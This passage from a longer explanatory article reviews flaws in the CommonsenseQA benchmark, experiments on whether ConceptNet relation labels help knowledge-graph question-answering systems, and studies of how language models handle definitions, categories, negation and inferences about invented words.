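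There may be little room left for improvement, because some of the official answers are doubtful. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues had people rate each answer to 125 of the questions separately, from "impossible" to "very likely". For 22.4% of the questions, the answer with the highest average rating was not the official one, usually because the question was ambiguous or an answer did not fit the question's wording.

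This doesn't mean that 22.4% of the official answers are wrong, because only five people rated each answer and they did not see the alternatives. When other people saw the whole question, their majority choice agreed with the official answer 87.4% of the time overall, 70.4% on the doubtful questions and 92.6% on the others. GPT-4's accuracy fell further, from 92.0% on the other questions to 59.3% on the doubtful ones.

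A model that always chose what most people choose would therefore score about 87%. To score far above that, it would have to give the official answer to some questions where most people choose another. It might do this by being right more often than the majority, or by learning the habits of the ten people who wrote most of the questions.

*VarBench* (2024) lists 29 faulty questions. One asks who a police officer is likely to work for. The official answer is "city", and the alternatives include "direct traffic" and "street". Another asks what someone must do before they shop. The official answer is "get money", but "have money" and "bring cash" are marked wrong.

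The shopping question shows a weakness in how Talmor and colleagues built the test. Answers that share a relation are hard to tell apart by association, but they may also all be true. Getting money, having money and bringing cash are all things you might need to do before shopping. Only the question's wording can make one answer right and the rest wrong, and this question isn't worded precisely enough to do that.

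In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check twelve multiple-choice tests against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exam questions. On CommonsenseQA, ten models averaged 77% on questions that broke two or more rules and 89% on the rest. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from badly written questions, though harder questions may also be harder to write well. The checkers agreed only moderately with human judges, and some of the rules are about style, such as keeping the answers similar in length.

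Balepur and colleagues also searched for the questions online, since a model might have memorised any that it saw during training. The models averaged 74% on the CommonsenseQA questions that were found online and 78% on the others. This is some evidence that memorising didn't inflate the scores, although a web search can't show what was in a model's training data.

### Does a high score show that a model can define words?

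In the sample that Talmor and colleagues checked, 6% of the questions needed a definition and 17% needed a category. A model with 90% accuracy could therefore have missed every definition question, but not every category question. The sample was small, but it suggests that a high score is reasonable evidence that a model knows what categories things belong to, and very little evidence that it knows definitions.

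The competing answers do test something close to the other half of a definition, which is what sets a thing apart. For example, ConceptNet lists windows as located at a house, so "window" could be a source concept, with "house", "office" and "train" as the three answers. A worker might then ask where you would close a window before going to bed. Choosing "house" requires knowing that people sleep in houses and seldom in offices, which is much closer to the meaning of "house" than the fact that houses have windows.

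But the model only has to distinguish the house from four alternatives, so almost any difference is enough. Sleeping there would not distinguish a house from a hotel. The details of the sunny day and the upright cup single out the waterfall in the same way, and nobody would put either in a definition of "waterfall".

Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Answering "What is a house?" on the Vocabulary subtest meant searching more than a thousand ConceptNet links, whereas each CommonsenseQA question comes with five choices. A model may pick the best of five answers and still give a typical feature rather than a definition when it has to answer in its own words.

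Research on similar tests is another reason for caution. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four other well-known commonsense tests and eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a speaker is hinting at. After allowing for model size and general ability, they found that the commonsense scores consistently helped to predict results on only a few of the tasks. The study didn't include CommonsenseQA or any task about definitions, but if commonsense scores predict so little about tasks that need common sense, they may not predict how well a model defines words.

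A multiple-choice test of definitions would need different wrong answers from those in CommonsenseQA. For "What is a house?", the choices would have to include both "a building that people live in" and "something with windows". CommonsenseQA's method is unlikely to produce that question, even with IsA put back, because it takes four of the five answers from a single relation. ConceptNet links "building" to "house" by IsA and "windows" by HasA, so the two would rarely be answers to the same question.

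## Do question-answering systems use the relation labels?

Talmor and colleagues used ConceptNet to write the CommonsenseQA questions, and other researchers soon gave ConceptNet to the systems that answer them. These systems receive each fact with its relation label and learn from training questions how much each label should count, without being told which relations to permit, so they could in principle develop their own relation filter. Experiments suggest that they respond to the labels, but that a system trained without labels may score only about one percentage point lower.

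ConceptNet's blog describes an early example, the top system in a 2018 reading competition. The system looked up which ConceptNet relations connected the words of a story, a question and each possible answer, and fed the results into a neural network. One question was whether people in a sauna had sat on the floor or on a bench. Knowing that saunas contain benches helps answer this, even if the story never mentions a bench.

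### From a question to a scored answer

Later systems retrieve a whole piece of the graph. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, combined ConceptNet with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Suppose a question mentions a crab and one of the possible answers is "salt water". The system works through these steps:

1. It finds the ConceptNet concepts that the question and the answer mention, including "crab" and "salt water".
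2. It retrieves the concepts that lie on short paths between them, up to two edges long. This brings in "sea" and "ocean".
3. RoBERTa estimates how relevant each retrieved concept is to the question and answer, and the system keeps the best 200.
4. The system adds a node for the full text of the question and answer, and links it to the concepts they mention.
5. A graph neural network represents each node as a list of numbers. In each of five rounds, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The effect of a neighbour depends partly on the relation label and on whether each concept came from the question, the answer or neither.
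6. The system combines the result with RoBERTa's own reading of the text to give the answer a score.

It repeats this for all five answers and picks the one with the highest score. Training adjusts RoBERTa and the graph network together.

The first step, matching a question's words to concepts in ConceptNet, is crude. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" Matching produces "pain" and "watch tv", but also "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which has several meanings. In the IQ study, researchers had to choose which concepts to drop from a question, while a graph network can learn to give the unhelpful ones less weight.

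KagNet also filters its facts, but by plausibility rather than relation. It scores every triple on a path, multiplies the scores and discards the path if the product is too low. This removed about a third of the paths. Without this step, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 55.3%.

Adding the graph helped some language models more than others. QA-GNN raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.7% to 73.4%. KagNet raised the accuracy of the older BERT-large from 55.8% to 57.2%, but when Lin and colleagues tried it with RoBERTa on a different set of questions, the score rose only from 77.47% to 77.56%.

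### How 42 relations became 17

These systems use a modified set of ConceptNet's relations. Lin and colleagues deleted some relations and merged others, reducing the number from 42 to 17, so that the graph would have more edges of each kind. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) followed the same approach and list the mergers in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*.

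| New label | ConceptNet relations it covers |
|---|---|
| IsA | IsA, InstanceOf, DefinedAs |
| PartOf | PartOf, HasA (reversed) |
| RelatedTo | RelatedTo, SimilarTo, Synonym |
| AtLocation | AtLocation, LocatedNear |
| Causes | Causes, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal (reversed) |
| HasSubevent | HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent, HasLastSubevent, HasPrerequisite, Entails, MannerOf |
| Antonym | Antonym, DistinctFrom |

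The remaining relations, such as CapableOf and HasProperty, keep their own labels. The systems also add a reversed copy of every relation, for a total of 34 relations.

Merging DefinedAs with IsA makes sense for definitions, since DefinedAs is so rare. But a synonym for "house", such as "dwelling", would get the same label as a loose association, such as "servant". Converting HasA to PartOf works for "a house has windows", which becomes "windows are part of a house". Shen and Kejriwal note that HasA is often the reverse of PartOf. But ConceptNet also lists ghosts among the things houses have, and the same rule would make them parts of houses.

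Merging also weakens the systems' explanations. For a question about where a child sits at a desk, Feng and colleagues show a path from "child" to "classroom" by AtLocation, and from "classroom" to "schoolroom" by Synonym. After merging, the second edge indicates only that the two words are related. If a system makes little use of the labels, this may be because merging removed some useful distinctions before training began.

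### Training on one group of relations at a time

In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a relation filter. They surveyed 20 sources of commonsense knowledge, including ConceptNet and WordNet, and sorted their relations by hand into 13 groups. They then trained RoBERTa-large on facts from one group at a time and compared the results.

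To do this, they turned facts from five of the sources into multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. They left out RelatedTo. They also had no questions about comparisons such as "faster than", because the only source for those was not in their combined graph. After training, they tested the model on CommonsenseQA and on Social IQa, which has three-choice questions about social situations. They had not trained it on either test's questions.

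The table gives the main ConceptNet relations in each group and the average accuracy over three runs.

| Group | Main ConceptNet relations | Training questions | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | UsedFor, CapableOf | 63,862 | 67.4% | 54.8% |
| Temporal | Causes, HasSubevent, HasPrerequisite | 312,628 | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Quality | HasProperty | 116,593 | 65.7% | 60.0% |
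| Desire or goal | Desires, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal | 194,906 | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Spatial | AtLocation, LocatedNear | 21,726 | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| Part-whole | HasA, PartOf, MadeOf | 87,765 | 63.0% | 52.6% |
| Taxonomic | IsA, InstanceOf, MannerOf | 340,609 | 62.6% | 52.2% |
| Similarity | Synonym, SimilarTo, DefinedAs | 166,575 | 61.4% | 53.5% |
| Other relations | HasContext | 242,759 | 58.2% | 51.3% |
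| Distinctness | Antonym, DistinctFrom | 20,286 | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Lexical | FormOf, DerivedFrom | 107,861 | 49.9% | 49.0% |
| Creation | CreatedBy | 304 | 49.9% | 47.8% |
| All groups together | | | 66.2% | 61.0% |
| No added training | | | 45.0% | 47.3% |

The choice of relations made a difference on CommonsenseQA, where the best group added 22 points and the worst added five. Training on utility or temporal facts alone worked about as well as training on everything, so a filter that kept only one of those groups would have lost little on this test.

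Some of the improvement probably had little to do with the facts, though. The creation group had only 304 questions but added almost five points on CommonsenseQA, so the model may have been learning how to handle multiple-choice questions.

On Social IQa, the most useful groups matched the topics of the questions. These questions correspond to relations in ATOMIC, a collection of facts about what people do, why they do it and what happens next. For questions about people's intentions or what they need to do beforehand, the matching group was almost the only one that helped much.

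The match was looser on CommonsenseQA. Nearly half of its questions came from AtLocation triples, but spatial training helped less than utility training, perhaps because the spatial group was much smaller. Even for questions from Antonym triples, utility training helped more than training on antonyms and other contrasts.

Ilievski and colleagues suggest that training on some groups of relations helped little because RoBERTa could already answer questions about them. The lexical group fits this explanation, since RoBERTa answered 90.1% of its questions correctly before any added training. But RoBERTa also started with one of the higher scores on the utility questions, 67.9%, and training on that group still helped the most on CommonsenseQA. Its lowest starting score was on the group of other relations, at 37.6%, barely better than guessing, and training on that group helped relatively little.

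The experiment is a limited test of relation filters because the groups also differ in size, subject matter and source, which could also explain the differences in results. A fairer comparison would use the same number of questions from each group. The experiment also filtered the data the model learned from, whereas the IQ study filtered the answers its system could give.

The most interesting result for definitions is that the taxonomic group, which contains IsA, had the most training questions but finished seventh of twelve on CommonsenseQA. This is not surprising, because CommonsenseQA's creators had removed the IsA triples, and a test of definitions might rank the groups very differently. The grouping is also debatable, since Ilievski and colleagues put DefinedAs with synonyms, while Feng and colleagues merged it with IsA.

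In another experiment, Ilievski and colleagues wrote facts out as sentences and used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They grouped these lists by similarity into 13 clusters. The clusters matched the relation groups only weakly, with an agreement score of 0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Contrasts such as antonyms did form their own cluster. For most other facts, the concepts seemed to affect the clustering more than the relation between them did.

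### Changing the labels after training

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether systems use the graph as a person would. They trained two systems with the normal ConceptNet graph, then altered every edge without retraining the systems. The two systems were Feng and colleagues' network, MHGRN, and a simpler one called a Relation Network (RN). Both used BERT-base to read the text.

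The researchers altered the graph in five ways. They swapped labels between random edges, gave each edge the least plausible label, reconnected edges to the wrong concepts, or deleted all but ten edges. In the fifth method, a program learned by trial and error to choose labels that made the facts implausible while keeping the system's answers correct.

The second test in the table, OpenBookQA, consists of elementary science questions with four choices each.

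| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Labels swapped at random | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible labels | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Edges reconnected | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
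| Labels chosen by the program | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, swapping the relation labels removed the graph's entire benefit, even though every concept and connection was still in place. This is good evidence that both systems used the labels.

Raman and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the systems reason about the graph as people do. They point to the last row, where the facts made little sense but accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by less than two points. This shows that the labels don't have to make sense to a person, but the systems may still have used them. The program had learned to choose labels that led to correct answers, and it may have found some that worked as a kind of code.

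On OpenBookQA, deleting almost the entire graph made practically no difference, so the systems could hardly have been using its facts. They still did better than BERT-base without a graph. When the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros, accuracy was 64.8% for the Relation Network and 66.4% for MHGRN, so more than half of the improvement over BERT-base remained. Much of the benefit must have come from something other than the facts, perhaps how the extra network affected training.

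The researchers also asked people to rate the paths that MHGRN relied on most for questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, relevance to the question and answer averaged 0.08 for the original CommonsenseQA paths and 0.12 for the program's altered paths. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so the difference between the two scores means little. But both scores are low, which suggests that even the original facts and labels rarely explained an answer.

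### Counting edges

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, tested which parts of these systems were needed for accuracy, using a method that sets unneeded parts of a network to zero during training. The method could remove the initial numbers representing each concept without reducing accuracy, but not nearly as much of the part that reads the edges. That part takes in both the relation label and whether each concept comes from the question or the answer, so the result doesn't show how much the label contributes alone.

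They then built a much simpler system. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on the relation label and where the two concepts come from. It sums these numbers across the graph and adds the total to RoBERTa's score for the answer. This "soft counter" has about 3,000 adjustable values, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network. They also tried counting how often each type of edge occurs and feeding the counts into a small neural network.

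| System | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large without a graph | 68.7% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% |
| Plain tally, single edges | 73.6% |
| Plain tally, paths of up to two edges | 74.1% |
| Soft counter | 74.5% |

The counters did at least as well as QA-GNN, although their input didn't show which concepts the edges joined. An IsA edge between "dog" and "animal" counts the same as one between "pen" and "write", provided the concepts come from the same parts of the question and answer. The soft counter also worked best with only the concepts that the question and answer mention, without intermediate concepts like "sea" and "ocean".

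This is strong evidence that the larger systems do not succeed by following chains of facts. The relation labels may still be useful, because the counters use little other information. Wang and colleagues do not compare these results with a count that ignores the labels, so their results do not show how much the labels help.

The soft counter's learned values look a little like a relation filter. An IsA edge from an answer concept to a question concept counts for 0.31, while an IsA edge in the other direction counts for only 0.07. The highest values, up to 0.96, belong to edges between two concepts in the question. These edges probably have little effect on which answer is chosen, since all five choices share the same question and so get roughly the same number of points from them.

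AtLocation edges between the question and the answer are not among the 30 highest values, although AtLocation was the most common source of CommonsenseQA questions. This may be because most wrong answers have the same relation to the source concept as the right answer.

### Why removing the labels costs so little

Raman and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when the labels become wrong after training, but not how well a system could do if it had never had them. Yasunaga and colleagues tested this by removing the relation labels from QA-GNN's graph network. Accuracy on their development questions fell from 76.5% to 75.6%, while RoBERTa without a graph scored 73.1%. The labels therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the graph's benefit.

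One possible explanation is that the labels contain little information. Many of ConceptNet's edges have the vague label RelatedTo, and merging makes the labels even vaguer. But this can't be the full explanation, because swapping the labels hurt performance on CommonsenseQA so much.

The systems may also fail to use information that the knowledge base contains. KagNet uses the labels along each path, but when Lin and colleagues tried a network with separate parameters for each relation, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 55.1%. They thought the network had too many parameters to learn. More training questions might have helped, so this result doesn't show that the distinctions between relations are worthless.

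The test's design is probably the main reason, at least for CommonsenseQA. The most obvious clue, the answer's relation to the source concept, is little help, although a system can still use labels on edges to other concepts in the question. For OpenBookQA, the results of deleting edges suggest that the two systems hardly needed the graph's facts.

Larger language models have since reduced the need for a graph on these questions. UnifiedQA, a model about 30 times the size of RoBERTa-large, scored 79.1% on the official CommonsenseQA test, compared with 76.2% for RoBERTa with the soft counter. The best models Duan and colleagues tested in 2026 did even better.

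Labels should matter much more when the possible answers have different relations to the word being asked about. ConceptNet 5.8 has three edges between "house" and "windows", so a system that counted edges without looking at their labels could easily choose "windows" over "building" when asked "What is a house?" A system that gave more weight to IsA edges would be more likely to choose "building".

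## Definitions and associations in language models

A language model learns from text to predict words, and it has no edges to count or relation labels to filter. Users instead have to choose the wording of a prompt to get one kind of fact, which is a less strict form of relation filtering. For example, they can use "A house is a kind of ___" for what ConceptNet stores under IsA, and "A house has ___" for what it stores under HasA.

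### Wording as a filter

The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap in a prompt. Changing "is a kind of" to "has" changes all these probabilities, but a prompt can only make answers with the wrong relation less likely. The filter in the IQ study deleted any feature with the wrong relation, without changing the scores.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave BERT-large unfinished sentences and recorded its most likely completions. For "Birds have ___", the top completion was "wings", with a probability of about 17%, followed by "nests", "feathers", "died" and "eggs". "Died" appeared because "have" also forms the past tense. "Skills can be ___" was meant to elicit what people do with skills. The top completion was "acquired", but the second was "useful", which is a property.

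More explicit wording in a prompt doesn't always help. *RaTE* (2023), which uses language models to check category hierarchies, gives "seafood is a kind of joke" as an example of a completion a model can produce. It also describes earlier work in which, on one dataset, BERT produced better categories with "is a" than with "is a type of".

Petroni and colleagues compare a prompt to the name of a relation in an ordinary knowledge base. If the facts are stored under "works-for", a search for "is-working-for" finds nothing. A language model produces an answer for either wording, but one answer may be better than the other, so a poor answer may be due to the prompt's wording. The researchers therefore treat their scores as a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the models.

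### LAMA and ConceptNet's facts

The LAMA (Language Model Analysis) test includes 11,458 English facts from ConceptNet, covering 16 relations. It pairs each fact with an Open Mind Common Sense sentence that contains both concepts, then hides the second concept. The model ranks about 21,000 words as possible answers, without extra training on ConceptNet.

| System | First answer correct |
|---|---|
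| BERT-large | 19.2% |
| BERT-base | 15.6% |
| ELMo 5.5B | 6.2% |
| Transformer-XL | 5.7% |
| Always giving the relation's most frequent answer | 4.8% |

BERT-large did four times as well as the simple baseline in the last row, but it still missed four facts in five. Some of the misses were reasonable answers. For "A pond is for ___", the expected answer was "fish", but BERT-large ranked "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing" higher. The scoring allowed for other answers that the data listed as correct, but not for sensible answers missing from the data.

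LAMA could not test whole definitions, such as "a building that people live in" for "house", because each answer had to be a single word or part of a word, like "building".

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best models of 2026 answered about 90% of a sample of CommonsenseQA questions, although choosing among five answers is much easier than ranking 21,000.

A correct completion also doesn't show that the model used the relation. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may just have learned which words often occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested this by adding a misleading word to LAMA's prompts, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", or by adding a negation. Its subtitle, "Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly", illustrates the errors it found.

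### "A robin is not a bird"

Negation is a good way to separate meaning from association. "Robin" and "bird" are equally associated in "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird", but only the first sentence is true.

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on sentences about 18 nouns from a psychology experiment, comparing the probabilities it gave to a true and a false ending for each sentence. After "A robin is a", BERT should give "bird" a higher probability than "tree". After "A robin is not a", it should do the reverse. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability for every positive sentence and for none of the negative ones.

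| Sentence | BERT-large's five likeliest words |
|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon |
| A robin is not a ___ | robin, bird, penguin, man, fly |
| A hammer is a ___ | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device |
| A hammer is not a ___ | hammer, weapon, tool, gun, rock |

In the positive sentences, the right category was among BERT's top five words for all 18 nouns, and whenever it wasn't first, BERT had repeated the noun, as in "a hammer is a hammer". Nearly the same words came up after "is not a", so these completions mostly show which words go with "robin" and "hammer", rather than whether BERT knew what kind of thing each noun named.

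People have little reason to write that a robin is not a tree, so BERT's training text probably contained few such sentences. BERT did much better on a small set of negative sentences that someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". People also have some trouble with the robin sentences at first. In the original experiment, their brain activity about 400 milliseconds after the last word suggested that they still expected "bird" after "A robin is not a". Unlike BERT, people get the answer right when they have time to think.

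Newer models still have difficulty with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Given two possible answers, the models preferred the correct one for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negative ones.

Adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right answer for at least 95% of the prompts, but often not far enough to put that answer first. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' later layers, which made words associated with the negated concept more likely. Switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy on negative prompts to 64–69%.

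In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) included two commercial models. They took questions that each model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and added a negation. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. On unfinished sentences, the format closest to Ettinger's, the figures were 56% and 49%.

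When the two models did change their answer, the new answer was of the right type about 95% of the time (for example, another city in place of Madrid). They were good at staying within the category but much worse at excluding one member of it, and a definition requires both.

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, though, and a model might reasonably take the "not" for a typing mistake, which could explain some of the repeated answers. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 100% in *Not What You Meant* (2026), which asked models to apply stated rules for negation to short logic programs, so it can handle negation very well when the task is clearly about negation. The wording of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when a prefix such as "un-" replaced "not" in sentences with the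 same meaning.

### Kinds and parts in different wordings

A model that identifies a robin as a bird should also identify robins as birds. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which BERT named the right category for 68% of singular nouns but only 44% of plural ones. They concluded that BERT's knowledge of categories was not robust.

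Yes-or-no questions can overstate a model's knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) tested models with questions like "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" and made false versions by replacing "feline" with an unrelated category, such as "vehicle". A model could answer both versions correctly just because it associates "cat" more closely with "feline" than with "vehicle".

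Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, made this shortcut much harder to use. They gave models two dictionary definitions without the words they defined, and removed any pair in which a definition revealed its word. The model had to choose one of five relations: the first thing is a kind of the second, or the reverse; the first is a part of the second, or the reverse; or the two are opposites. They then gave the model the same definitions in reverse order.

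Given the definitions of "house" and "building", the model should answer that the first is a kind of the second, and give the opposite answer when the order is reversed. Given those of "window" and "house", it should identify a part and a whole. The original question about houses depended on this distinction between IsA and HasA.

The 17 models, which included Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, generally did poorly on the 3,069 pairs. Only eight were significantly better than chance. Without worked examples, only one model significantly outperformed a small classifier trained for the task, and with five, two did. The models often gave contradictory answers about kinds when the order changed. They often failed to recognise parts in either order.

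The models had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first. The scores are averages over five languages, including Greek and Turkish, and many pairs had definitions in two different languages. A model might do considerably better in English if it could reason first. But unfamiliar terminology doesn't seem to explain the results, because replacing terms like "meronym" with "is a part of" made no significant difference in early trials.

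A model that can write good definitions of "house" and "window" may still be unreliable at inferring from such definitions how houses and windows are related.

### From robins to wugs

If you know what kind of thing something is, you should also be able to infer a good deal about it. If you hear that a wug is a robin, you can guess that it flies. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested 22 models on this kind of inference, from small versions of BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

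One study tested language models on 521 familiar concepts and 3,645 properties. It compared the probability a model gave a property after each of two concepts, as in "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly". The models did well when the two concepts had little in common, such as a bear and a bottle for "can breathe", but much worse when they were similar, such as a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal". Each correct concept was compared with four alternatives, three similar and one random. Even the best model, GPT-J, gave the property a higher probability after the correct concept than after all four alternatives only 53% of the time.

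The models' mistakes on similar concepts are a kind of overgeneralisation. For example, "birds fly" is a fair generalisation, but a model that treats penguins much like other birds will wrongly predict that they fly.

The next tests introduced made-up words:

| Test | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar animals | A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
| A made-up animal | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
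| A distracting sentence first | The same, with "A dax is a penguin" at the start | 59.2% |
| A distracting sentence in between | The same, with the penguin sentence in the middle | 47.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on all four. In the second row, the models seem to apply the properties of robins to wugs. But they also chose correctly for the wug in 41% of the cases where they had been wrong about the animals themselves, so some of their success can't have come from knowing about robins and penguins.

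The distracting sentences are more revealing because the model has to keep track of which made-up animal is which. The average fell to chance when the penguin was mentioned last. GPT-J scored about 24% on the items it had got right in their familiar version, which suggests that it usually gave the property to whichever animal came last. The larger GPT-3 models also scored below chance on a smaller set of these sentences. Misra and colleagues did not test people on the sentences. People might make some of the same mistakes, though probably less often than GPT-J.

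For *XCOMPS* (2025), He, Nie and colleagues later translated this test's questions about familiar concepts into 17 languages and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B. The model did well at choosing a toaster over a wren as the thing used for heating food, but did worse when the alternative was a coffee maker or a refrigerator. XCOMPS has no wug sentences, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would still give the robin's properties to the dax.

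In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn about new things. They invented eight things and arranged them in a family tree, so that closer relatives shared more properties. They then continued training two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, on ordinary text mixed with sentences that described these properties but never named the categories.

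One of the things also had a property that the training text never mentioned for its closest relative. The models still assigned a higher probability to the relative having this property than to it having properties of more distant things. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared. They could also reconstruct the whole family tree from the internal representations of the smaller OLMo 2 model.

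AnalogySpace makes the same kind of guess, as when it scored "school" as a dwelling in the earlier toy example.

Larger language models generalised in this way less than smaller ones when trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues regard this as a weakness and suggest that larger models memorise individual facts instead of learning the categories. This may be an advantage for definitions, because a model that memorises "people live in it" as a fact about "house" is less likely to extend it to "school".

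### Knowledge bases written by models

If language models contain so many everyday facts, researchers can use them to write new knowledge bases. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a language model called COMET on triples from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. COMET takes the first concept and the relation in a triple and writes the second concept (*Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, 2021). For example, given "drinking coffee" and a relation for what has to happen first, it can produce "pouring coffee".

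Before COMET generates anything, the user chooses a relation from the list used in its training data. Choosing a relation this way is stricter than writing a prompt in ordinary words, but COMET can still generate a bad answer for the chosen relation, and it can learn from ConceptNet's mislabelled facts.

Bosselut and colleagues had people rate COMET's output. Raters accepted up to 91.7% of its first answers for ConceptNet-style facts and up to 77.5% for ATOMIC-style ones. These ratings don't distinguish definitions from typical features.

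*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) used GPT-3 to generate commonsense facts and a separately trained critic model to filter out poor ones. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the remaining facts. They report that their collection was larger, more diverse and of higher quality than one written by people, and that the small model's commonsense was better than GPT-3's.

The prompts determine which relations are collected, and the critic then filters the results for quality. The project collected causal knowledge of the kind found in ATOMIC, such as what an event leads to. A collection like this is a poor source of definitions, such as what a house is, however accurate the critic is.

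GPTKB has no fixed list of relations. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes how its makers built the first version:

1. They asked GPT-4o-mini for triples about one subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. The model picked out the named entities, such as people and places, among the answers.
3. Each of these became a new subject, and the process repeated.
4. A final stage consolidated the results.

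The run took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples with 567,000 different relations. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a version of similar size from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), which is also designed to distinguish different things that share a name, has 38.4 million triples and about 207,600 relations.

GPTKB has far too many relations to sort by hand into those that help define things and those that don't, so a relation filter would have the same problem as with Quasimodo's open predicates. The method also follows named entities, so "house" could appear as an answer or a category but would not normally become a subject with facts of its own. GPTKB is therefore more useful for looking up named entities, such as the White House, than for defining common nouns such as "house".

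*GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building such a knowledge base from any model, deliberately records false triples along with true ones, because its purpose is to show what the model contains. Checking whether a triple is correct therefore requires outside evidence. The results also depend on the prompt, as *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) acknowledges, so a fact missing from the knowledge base may still be in the model.

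### Is "What is a house?" still difficult?

Current language models can usually give a dictionary-style definition of a word such as "house" on request, with a category and a distinguishing feature. Their training text includes many definitions and many answers to questions that begin "What is a".

The problem can come back when the request is less direct. A program that asks a model for facts about houses, as a knowledge-base builder would, is likely to get windows and roofs along with buildings and homes. The program then has to separate the facts that name a kind from those that name a part, and the results from Cao and colleagues suggest that a model may not do this reliably, at least when it has to answer immediately.

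A good definition of "house" is also weak evidence that a model can define words in general, because the model could have memorised it. New words are a better test. The wug sentences use one, but they give its category and test only whether the model can supply a property.

A more direct test could be based on Keil and Batterman's stories for children. A researcher could invent a word and write a few passages in which most of the examples share a striking feature, like palm trees on an island, but a less obvious feature, like being surrounded by water, determines whether the word applies. The model would then define the word and judge new cases, including one with the striking feature but not the defining one. If it accepted that case, it would be relying on typical features, as the youngest children did.
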